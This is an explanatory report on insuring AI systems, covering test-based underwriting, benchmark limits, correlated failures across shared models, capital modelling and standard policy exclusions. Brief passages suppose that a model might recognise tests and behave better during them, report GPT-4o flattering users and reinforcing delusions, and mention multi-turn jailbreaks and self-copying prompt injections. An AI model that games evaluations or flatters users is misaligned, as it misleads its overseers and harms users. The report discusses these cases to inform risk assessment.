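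This calculation no longer uses the 2% guess, because the contract counts every excess error as a $10 loss. Mosaic, a Bermuda insurer, sells similar cover with aiSure. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*, the cover pays automatically for defined performance failures. A customer with such a policy could still bear a large loss from a single error if the overall error rate stayed within the guarantee.

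Testing works even better for Barker, a company that uses AI to value luxury goods for lenders. Barker pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise. An insurer can compare past valuations with actual prices to see how often the model errs and how much the errors cost. Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, low-severity events.

Armilla sells standalone AI liability policies through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It evaluates AI systems, and Proeve reports that it uses more than 500 such evaluations in its underwriting. AIUC, which also works through Lloyd's, certifies a system before insuring it, in a process that includes thousands of simulated attacks. AIUC's first public customer was the AI voice company ElevenLabs, and the insurer Beazley carries the risk.

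| Insurer | What it examines | Losses that the results help to price |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | How the customer built the model, and its past error rate | Frequent errors with an agreed or measurable cost |
| Armilla | The AI system, informed by earlier evaluations | Liability for errors such as made-up statements, if the insurer can estimate how many lead to claims |
| AIUC | The agent's safeguards, its test results and the company's practices | Errors and security failures by business agents, with the same condition |

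AIUC certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. Trout and colleagues compare how AIUC-1 and three other standards deal with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source documents, and the system must pass tests by an outside party. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends safeguards but is voluntary. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has a general rule about invalid outputs, and the international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations.

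Of the four, only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores in standard tests, which it must repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, so companies must do more work to keep up. Four of the comparison's listed authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, and the others take no position on how AIUC-1 ranks.

A certificate alone is little help in setting a price, because the underwriter needs the scores behind it. If the pass mark were an error rate of 1%, agents with error rates of 0.5% and 0.9% would both pass, but the second agent's pure premium would be 80% higher, all else equal. AIUC-1 also contains no controls for the company that supplies the underlying model, so it isn't much help in pricing a frontier developer's liability.

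### Why a good score may not mean few claims

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a report published that June, Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, asked how insurers could assess such models if independent evaluators couldn't test them. The report also said, in a passage Proeve quotes, that current evaluation methods in general "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

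Most of this criticism concerns benchmarks, standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) explains that leading models score so close to the maximum on some benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which can raise the score without making the model more reliable. Even without such training, a high score measures ability, and a very able model may still misread an instruction and pay the wrong person.

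Trout and colleagues largely agree. They call benchmarks "blunt instruments" that are useful for an initial sorting of applicants but less useful for pricing a particular system. The furniture shop's underwriter used new conversations about refunds, so a saturated or leaked benchmark wouldn't affect the result.

Two of Gallagher Re's objections also apply to tailored tests. People can ask a deployed agent almost anything, so no test covers every case, and testing one customer's agent doesn't show whether other customers' agents would fail at the same time. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* also reports Pocock's concern that aiming for the same scores will make models more alike.

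The range of possible inputs matters most for rare losses. If the shop's agent never leaked a customer's address in 2,000 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or 750 leaks a year. To show with the same confidence that leaks occur less than once in a million conversations, the testers would need about three million conversations without a leak. Attack testing can find some rare failures faster, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give the underwriter a probability. Testing is therefore most useful for deployers' frequent, small losses, for which claims also build up fastest, and least useful for the rare, enormous losses that insurers worry about when covering developers.

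The test conversations may also differ from real ones. Munich Re's slides describe two ways a model can get worse after it goes into use. Customers may start asking different questions (covariate shift), as when the shop begins selling children's beds and parents ask about safety. Or the right answer to an old question may change (concept drift), as when the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. Trout and colleagues also warn that in a long conversation, a model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after ten attempts.

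The model can also change. Suppose the developer updates it the day after a quarterly test, and the agent's error rate triples to 1.5%. Before the next test, the agent will make about 1,250 extra errors. At the same 2% and $400, these will cost $10,000, half of the annual pure premium for ordinary mistakes. The next 2,000 test conversations should produce around 30 errors instead of 10, so the insurer would very probably notice, but only after three months of higher losses. It could notice sooner if the shop had to report model changes and retest after each one.

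A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A model could learn to do something similar in training without anybody intending it. An insurer can look for this by comparing a random sample of real conversations with the test results. That would expose a model that often misbehaves with real customers, but probably not one that does so once in a million conversations.

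Thorough testing can also cost too much for small policies. Running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad set of benchmarks, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Gallagher Re's report. The furniture shop's insurer might be able to spend that on a $35,000 policy, but not every quarter. For a customer paying $700, it would have to rely on cheap automated tests or a certificate paid for by someone else.

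### Testers who also sell insurance

Proeve objects that Armilla's or AIUC's evaluation of a system is not independent when the same company also sells cover for it. A company that wants to sell a policy has a reason to pass the applicant. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers have a better incentive than other testers, because an insurer that passes a bad system has to pay its claims. They cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, few if any of which are accredited by the national accreditation body.

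A tester has the strongest incentive to test accurately when it pays the claims itself. Beazley carries the risk on AIUC's policies, so AIUC's incentive depends on how much of its income it loses when claims are high. Even if AIUC bore every loss, a buyer comparing insurers would still struggle to tell whether AIUC's scores meant the same as Armilla's.

Proeve would like an independent body to stand between customers and insurers, as a credit rating agency stands between borrowers and lenders. The comparison is a little awkward, since before the 2008 financial crisis rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that issued them. The think tank CSIS proposes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that governments license independent verifiers. A regulator could then punish lenient verifiers, but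 customers might still shop around for the most lenient one.

An independent tester might also get better access than an insurer. According to Proeve, customers worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers sometimes prefer not to look, because a customer might sue them if they found a weakness and did nothing about it.

### What questionnaires achieved in cyber insurance

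*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends that AI insurers copy cyber insurers' security questionnaires. It says these questionnaires improved security in many companies, but gives no claims data. But Proeve says that half of the applicants who reported using multi-factor authentication (a second check on a user's identity, such as a code sent to a phone) had not set it up properly. He says insurers began checking the answers independently only after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021.

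Trout and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars doubt cyber insurers have made their customers much safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws lessons for AI from cybersecurity. Trout's earlier article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics of insurers' role as private regulators accuse some insurers of encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

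Trout and colleagues offer opposing evidence. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios did far better than the market average. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware losses surged. They attribute this partly to better customer selection and help in preventing losses. But they sorted the insurers by their results, so some gap would appear even if the insurers differed only in luck, and luck matters more in a year with many large claims.

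Their other evidence is a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by about 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made the insured firms safer or chosen safer ones, and either would suggest that underwriting works. But careful firms may simply be more likely to buy insurance. Neither set of figures matches customers' questionnaire answers or audit results to their later claims, which would directly test whether the answers predict losses.

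Many cyber insurers now also scan customers' systems from the outside for weaknesses that a hacker could see. In *External Scanning for Insurance*, Gallagher Re's Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter (2022) expected technology to play a key role in cyber underwriting without replacing traditional methods. Proeve thinks outside scans would help less with AI. An outsider may be able to test whether a public chatbot resists prompt injection, but can't see how much money an agent is allowed to spend or who has to approve it. Munich Re's Michael von Gablenz also thinks questions are not enough, and told Risk & Insurance that his team had developed a new underwriting approach and pricing method for AI (*AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*, 2026).

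### Safety standards for electricity and anaesthesia

Insurers have had more success with physical dangers. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. UL wrote standards and tested products, and its mark became an informal test of whether equipment was insurable. In 1995 UL investigated a device that cuts the power when wiring produces dangerous sparks, and in 1996 it published a standard for the device. US electrical codes required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although the device did not cause the whole decline.

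That standard took four years to go from investigation to legal code, about as long as ChatGPT has been available to the public. AI agents also change far more often than toasters do. AIUC tries to keep up by revising its standard and running tests every quarter, but this gives it little time to learn whether one version reduces losses before it issues another.

American fire insurers also use scores to set prices. They rate towns from 0 to 105.5 on their fire departments, water supply and emergency communications, and charge less where the rating is better. Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents. AI insurers can't yet check their ratings against decades of claims the way fire insurers can.

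The Closed Claims Project, started by malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists, had larger effects. Researchers studied confidential claims to find out what had gone wrong and recommended safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Medicine improved in other ways over those decades, but Trout and colleagues report that experts widely regard the project and similar efforts by insurers as a major cause. The researchers already had claims to study, whereas AI insurers will have to pay some first, though they could collect enough to study sooner by pooling them.

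## Pricing the chance that many policyholders lose at once

Testing the furniture shop's agent helps an insurer price one policy, but the insurer also needs to know whether a thousand other customers' agents would fail in the same week. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but could not cope if one AI developer's mistake led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once. Kalinich is also a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

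A thousand claims of $400,000 cost an insurer the same as one claim of $400 million. The danger is that the insurer prices the policies as separate risks, holds little capital against them and then has to pay on hundreds of them at once. Insurers call a build-up of policies that a single cause could trigger "accumulation".

### Causes that policyholders share

The most obvious cause of simultaneous losses is a fault in a model that many policyholders use. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. A change like this can reach every product built on the model. Leung and colleagues contrast such failures with hurricanes, which strike from outside and whose damage insurers can estimate from measures of strength such as wind speed. Insurers have no comparable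 measure for a faulty model.

Agents built on different models can still share a vulnerability. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that affected every agent made with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed customers' sales records. Researchers have also demonstrated prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another, though none has yet caused a major loss. A new model can also raise everybody's risk even if nothing goes wrong with it. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, can find and exploit flaws in software that businesses already use.

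A faulty update can come from a supplier that doesn't make AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so one bad configuration at one of them could stop agents built on several developers' models.

Agents can also cause losses by reacting to one another. Trading algorithms have done this in sudden market crashes, when one program's sales lowered the price and led others to sell. Trout and colleagues recount an experiment in which two agents each recognised a scam but then agreed with each other instead of checking independently. They doubt that more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

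Finally, a court could decide that businesses are liable for a kind of AI error that nobody had thought to sue over. Policyholders with different models, cloud providers and safeguards might all face claims, some for things their AI agents did years earlier. Trout and colleagues say unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

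### The variance of correlated claims

Suppose an insurer has n policies, each with a chance p of a claim, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. At ρ = 0 the claims have no tendency to arrive together, and at ρ = 1 either every policyholder claims or none does. Each policy adds p(1−p) to the variance of the number of claims. Each policy also adds ρp(1−p) for every other policy in the portfolio, so

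variance = n·p(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

When losses are uncorrelated, the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ordinary pooling. With 1,000 policies, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance, and a correlation of 0.01 makes it eleven times as large.

When claims are correlated, selling more policies makes an insurer's total claims more predictable only up to a point. The standard deviation as a share of expected claims falls towards √(ρ(1−p)/p) instead of zero, where p is the chance of a claim on each policy and ρ is the correlation between claims on any two policies. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.01, that limit is about 99%. The results of an insurer with a million such policies would then vary as much, relative to expected claims, as those of an insurer with 100 independent ones.

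### A portfolio of 1,000 deployers

In a hypothetical portfolio, 1,000 deployers each buy a policy with a $10 million limit. Each deployer has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, or $100,000 a policy, which is the pure premium.

If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay no more than 19 claims, or $190 million, in at least 199 years out of 200. That $190 million is the 99.5th percentile of its yearly losses, the level European Union rules use to set insurers' capital. Pure premiums cover the expected $100 million, and the insurer needs capital for the other $90 million. At a cost of 8% a year, the capital load is $7.2 million, or $7,200 a policy, which brings the premium before expenses and profit to about $107,000.

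Now suppose all 1,000 deployers use the same model. Each year there is a 1% chance of a fault in that model, and if the fault occurs, each deployer has a 40% chance of a full loss. Each deployer's total risk stays at 1% if its chance of an independent loss is lowered to 0.6%. The pure premium is still $100,000, and tests of any one deployer's agent might give the same results as before.

In a year with a fault, the insurer expects about 404 claims: 400 from the fault and 4 from ordinary accidents among the other 600 deployers. Such a year comes about once a century, so the 99.5th percentile of annual losses is the median fault year, at $4.04 billion. The insurer therefore needs $3.94 billion of capital, which costs $315 million a year, or $315,000 a policy, and raises the premium to $415,000.

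Leung and colleagues argue that customers could not plausibly pay a premium that covered the largest possible correlated loss. Holding enough capital to pay all 1,000 limits would raise the premium in this example to about $892,000. Even the $415,000 premium is 4.2% of the limit, which is above the usual range for technology companies' professional liability insurance.

### Different disasters with the same correlation

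The correlation between any two policies in the second portfolio is about 0.16, and the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $400 million. An insurer that knew only the average and the standard deviation might assume a bell curve and put the 99.5th percentile at $1.1 billion. That would be far too low, because the portfolio loses around $60 million in 99 years out of 100 and around $4 billion in the other.

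Knowing the correlation doesn't fix this. In each row of the next table, every deployer has a 1% chance of a loss and the correlation is about 0.16.

| Yearly chance of a shared fault | Deployers it hits | Independent loss rate | Loss in a typical fault year | 99.5th percentile | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 0.1% | $1.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $250,000 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.6% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $415,000 |
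| 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.75% | $6.3 billion | $0.17 billion | $106,000 |

The last portfolio has the worst disaster but the lowest premium. Its fault occurs once in 250 years, just beyond the one-in-200 level that determines capital, so the insurer would hold almost no capital for it. The insurer could instead base capital on the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years (the expected shortfall), which is about $2.0 billion, $4.2 billion and $5.1 billion for the three rows. This ranks the portfolios sensibly, but the insurer still has to know whether the fault will occur once in 100 years or once in 250, and nobody has the data to determine that.

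Past claims may even reassure the insurer. In the second portfolio, an insurer that looked back over ten years would have a 90% chance of finding no fault year. If it found none, the policies would look independent and it would estimate ρ at about zero.

### Mapping who depends on what

Property insurers map the buildings they insure and add up the policy limits of those in a hurricane's path. An insurer covering AI risks can do something similar with a spreadsheet that lists each policy's limit, AI developer, model version, cloud company and outside tools. The most it could pay out if a particular developer, model version, cloud company or tool failed is the sum of the limits of the policies that depend on it.

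Surveys give a rough idea of what such a spreadsheet might contain. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies and found that 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. Each survey ranked a company its publisher had invested in first, since Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Wang and colleagues' firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI. The surveys also measured different things. Menlo divided up total usage, so its shares can't add up to more than 100%, whereas a16z counted every company that used a developer's models at all.

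The second kind of figure is more useful for estimating accumulation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI, 57% used Google and 35% used Anthropic. If the 1,000 deployers resembled those firms, the insurer would have $7.6 billion of limits exposed to OpenAI and $5.7 billion to Google, with many policies counted in both totals. These are upper bounds, since a firm might use OpenAI only for minor tasks such as editing emails.

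Official figures from Britain are lower. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model suppliers made up 44% of all model suppliers that firms reported, and the top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of cloud suppliers. The survey covered all kinds of AI, and only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier developers sell.

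No insurer can fill in the whole spreadsheet yet. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same three developers, cloud companies or tools, or how much agents from different businesses deal with one another. An insurer with silent AI cover may never have asked whether the customer uses AI, and the customer may not know either. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of large companies preferred to buy AI from established suppliers when they could. A firm that buys Microsoft's Copilot may not know whose model it uses or when Microsoft changes the model.

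Michael von Gablenz told Risk & Insurance that Munich Re had developed a new way to monitor accumulation from AI, but the article doesn't describe it. Some features of the company's aiSure cover would help. Leung and colleagues note that aiSure limits each guarantee, charges by volume and requires regular reports, which could reveal several customers' models getting worse at the same time.

### Writing catastrophe scenarios

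The map shows the limits at risk, and the insurer uses a scenario to estimate how much of them it would pay. In the invented portfolio, the 40% might come from a scenario in which a faulty update makes coding agents delete databases. Suppose 80% of deployers use the model and half of those lose their data before the developer withdraws the update. The insurer would then work out how many of them have backups, how long repairs would take and which losses the policies cover.

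Trout and colleagues want each scenario to specify exactly what counts as the event, how losses spread, and how large the one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year loss would be. They urge risk modelling firms and universities to start this work for AI. Cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, and those scenarios apply fairly well to AI agents, since an agent that loses its cloud service stops working, just as any other program would. Nobody has comparable experience with agents that keep running but do the wrong thing.

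Even for established scenarios, loss estimates can be very imprecise. A 2017 report for Lloyd's, described in ITPro's *Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion*, put the cost of a major cyberattack anywhere between $15 billion and $121 billion. The report attributed this eightfold range to a lack of precedents and data. A former head of PCS, a company that estimates insurers' catastrophe losses, explains in The Loop that he later had to compile his own database of the economic cost of cyber catastrophes because no central record existed.

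### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost insurers

Two events show how a shared cause can lead to claims. The NotPetya malware spread in June 2017 from a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped data from the networks of 300 companies, according to Carrier Management (2020). The second event began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It affected 8.5 million Windows devices, as Willard (2024) reports in *CrowdStrike outage insured losses to range from $540m to $1.08bn, says Parametrix*.

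The figures below for NotPetya and the WannaCry ransomware attack of the same year come from Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*. The CrowdStrike figures come from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) and cover only the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

| Event | Total loss | Insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $50–60 million | about 1% |
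| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | over $3 billion | about 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion | $0.54–1.08 billion | 10–20% |

Insured losses from the NotPetya cyberattack were concentrated in a few companies. Reinsurance News reports that the drug company Merck accounted for $2 billion, and three other companies together for about $1 billion. Most of Merck's claim, $1.75 billion, fell on policies that neither named nor excluded cyberattacks. An insurer that looked for exposure only in its cyber policies would have missed this, and one that looks only at its AI policies today could similarly miss AI losses that fall on its other policies.

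The CrowdStrike outage was closer to the invented portfolio. Parametrix put the average loss at $44 million per company. If that average covers only companies that lost money, about 120 of the 500 did, or a quarter, compared with the 40% hit by the shared fault in the example. Losses also depended heavily on the industry, averaging $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. Customers could expect little compensation from CrowdStrike, which offered credits worth about $60 million, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

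Other estimates of the insured loss were similar. Fortune (2024) reported a range of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysis firm CyberCube. In Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024), CyberCube said the outage might be the largest single loss in cyber insurance, but that it was far smaller than the losses leading insurers hold capital to cover.

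Leung and colleagues say their worry about shared models would prove exaggerated if a developer's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. Something close to this happened in cyber insurance in 2024. But Parametrix attributes the small share of losses that was insured to large retentions and low limits, so policyholders bore most of the loss. An AI insurer could protect itself in the same way, but its customers would have less protection.

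### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If models from different developers failed independently, an insurer could reduce its risk by covering users of several. Suppose the 1,000 deployers are split equally between three models, each with its own 1% chance of a fault that hits 40% of its users. The 99.5th-percentile loss drops from $4.0 billion to about $1.5 billion, and the premium from $415,000 to $210,000. But if 60% of faults affect all three models together, the 99.5th-percentile loss returns to $3.9 billion and most of the saving disappears.

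*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different developers tend to give the same wrong answers, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

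Having the same developer increased agreement on the first leaderboard by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their errors about 13 points more often. This is a problem for insurers because customers tend to pick the most accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers filling the same job. Each employer picked a model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every employer had chosen interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt poorly qualified, but if the models shared a bias, the same people might have grounds to sue all 20 employers.

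Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, a 2026 paper, argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on what the researcher assumes independent models would do, and on the models and questions sampled. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) addressed part of this problem. They asked 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and used the other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen.

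On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. Models therefore share errors beyond what tempting questions explain, though much less than the raw 60% suggests. Choosing dissimilar models seems to reduce the number of shared errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much stronger relationship. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the correlations between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers may have been in the training data, according to the paper. The measure also subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never influenced each other or learned from the same sources.

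None of these numbers can serve as the ρ an insurer needs to set a capital load. If every model makes the same kind of mistake but customers run into it on different days at a steady rate, their claims still average out over the year and the insurer can include them in the pure premium. A shared error causes accumulation when it affects many customers in the same period, for example if a tax rule changes in January and every model keeps quoting the old one. The studies still give an insurer good reason not to treat three developers as three independent risks.

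### Backups, staged updates and quick withdrawal

Trout and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. Each developer offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep another developer's model ready as a backup. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies they surveyed were using or testing at least three model families.

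Backups work best when a model stops responding, because the application can detect that and switch. It gets no such signal when an agent promises a refund the shop doesn't offer. Many companies also use several models because each is better at a different job, such as coding or customer support, rather than as backups. If a fault in any of three models could cause a full loss, a company that uses all three is nearly three times as likely to suffer that loss as a company that uses a single model. Even in an outage, thousands of applications might switch to the same backup and overload it. Trout and colleagues note that model developers have not yet shown that they are as reliable as the big cloud companies.

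Staged updates could help far more. Suppose the developer in the invented portfolio first releases each update to a tenth of its customers and catches every fault at that stage. A fault would then hit 4% of deployers instead of 40%. The 99.5th percentile would be about $460 million and the premium about $96,000, less than in the original portfolio with no shared fault, because expected losses would fall too. An insurer could reasonably offer a large discount to customers of a developer that did this reliably. The saving depends on detecting the fault early. Customers would notice a deleted database within hours, but they may not notice bad tax advice until the tax authority responds.

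The third defence, quick withdrawal, limits how long a fault does harm. OpenAI took a week to withdraw its GPT-4o update. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million devices, many of which staff had to repair by hand. Withdrawing a model can also cause losses, since businesses that depend on it may have to stop work or move to a model they haven't tested.

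One advantage of fast replacement, Trout and colleagues argue, is that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so hidden flaws have less time to build up than they did with toxic chemicals, where claims could arrive decades later. But replacing a model doesn't cancel claims over what the old one did. A court ruling could also create claims against users of every developer's models, even if the developers had staged their updates carefully.

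### Dividing the cost of capital

Once an insurer estimates how much capital the whole portfolio needs, it has to decide which customers pay for that capital. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 deployers use the shared model and the other 500 don't depend on it in any way. The 99.5th percentile loss is then about $2.1 billion, and capital costs $157 million a year. If the insurer spreads that cost equally, it adds $157,000 to each policy, and every deployer pays about $257,000 in total.

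The second group would be overpaying, because these deployers add little to losses in the bad year. Another insurer that covered only firms like them could charge little more than $107,000. They would switch to it, and the first insurer would keep only the 500 that share a model. To retain the second group, the first insurer has to charge each customer according to how much it adds to losses in the bad year. In this example, nearly all of the capital load falls on the deployers that share the model, at about $315,000 each.

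The calculation is easy once the insurer knows which policyholders belong in which group, but the map doesn't include that information. A deployer can also switch models midyear, after the insurer has set its price.

Correlation affects how many policies an insurer can sell as well as what it charges. With $1 billion of capital, an insurer could cover well over 100,000 independent deployers on these terms, but only about 250 that share the faulty model.

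Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable by excluding failures of upstream models, because most deployments still do narrow tasks, but they expect this to change quickly. Insurers also keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which protects them against a single huge claim but not against many claims at once. The policies in the invented portfolio had limits of only $10 million each and together produced a $4 billion loss.

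## Policy terms that decide which AI losses are covered

An insurer that can't price a loss reliably can still sell a policy if the terms exclude most of that loss. In the invented portfolio of 1,000 deployers, a fault in the shared model cost the insurer about $4 billion, and paying for the necessary capital raised the premium to $415,000. If the insurer adds a sublimit (a lower limit for one kind of loss) of $1 million per deployer for faults in another company's model, the same fault costs it about $440 million, and the premium before expenses and profit drops to about $94,000. Each affected deployer then has to cover the other $9 million itself.

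A retention leaves the policyholder to bear its small, frequent losses. Insurers can also set an aggregate limit, which caps the total they pay under one policy in a year. With a limit of $5 million per claim and an aggregate limit of $20 million, ten $5 million claims in one year cost the insurer $20 million instead of $50 million. This protects the insurer if claims are much more frequent than it assumed.

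Some affirmative AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model that the customer uses for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Listing the model lets the insurer base its price on the version it tested. But if the developer replaces that version, the customer may have no cover until the insurer agrees to add the new one. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, and an insurer could argue that this describes every frontier model.

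The policy's terms also determine which year's insurer pays. An occurrence policy covers accidents that happen during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes a decade later. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that professional and directors' liability policies are typically claims-made. They may also exclude mistakes made before a set date, called the retroactive date. Claims-made policies let an insurer know by the end of the year roughly how many claims it has to pay, which is useful for AI because prices soon go out of date.

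### When 1,000 claims count as one

Many liability policies contain a clause that treats related claims as a single claim. Its effect depends on the size of each claim.

Suppose a company sells a tax app built on a developer's model. After a faulty update, the app gives wrong advice to 1,000 customers, who all claim against the company. Its policy has a retention of $25,000 per claim, a limit of $5 million per claim and a yearly aggregate limit of $20 million.

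| Size of each claim | Total claims | Insurer pays if the claims are separate | Insurer pays if they count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20 million | nothing | $5 million |
| $30,000 | $30 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $40,000 | $40 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| $100,000 | $100 million | $20 million | $5 million |

If the claims are $40,000 each, the clause saves the insurer $10 million, and the company bears $35 million instead of $25 million. If they are $20,000 each, the company is better off with the clause, because no claim exceeds the retention on its own. Both sides therefore have a reason to see how large the claims are before deciding whether to call them related. The customers asked different questions and got different wrong answers, so a lawyer could argue that the claims are related or that they are not.

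The clause can also move claims from one year to another. If the first customer claims in November and the other 999 claim the following year, all 1,000 may count as one claim made in the first year. The second year's insurer then owes nothing. The first year's insurer may also refuse to pay if the company didn't report the November claim in time.

Such a clause works only within one policy, so it doesn't solve the insurer's accumulation problem. If the faulty update had harmed 1,000 companies, each with its own policy, the insurer would still have owed up to 1,000 policy limits. Leung and colleagues predict that insurers will respond by adding sublimits for such events or excluding failures at a model's supplier.

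### The three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most US commercial insurers use. In 2025 it began filing three optional generative AI exclusions with state regulators. Their proposed effective date was January 1, 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

| Form | Cover it changes | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
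|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate liability cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. A firm with CG 40 48 on its policy would not be covered if its chatbot's output defamed a rival, but would still be covered if the chatbot's instructions caused a fire.

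Verisk's new general liability exclusion forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but software that only scores loan applications is harder to classify because a score might count as a response.

The words "arising out of" in an exclusion may matter more than the definition of AI. Bloomberg Law warns that this wording is broader than excluding claims "for" a particular kind of loss, and may reach losses with only an incidental connection to AI. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could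 remove coverage for the whole claim.

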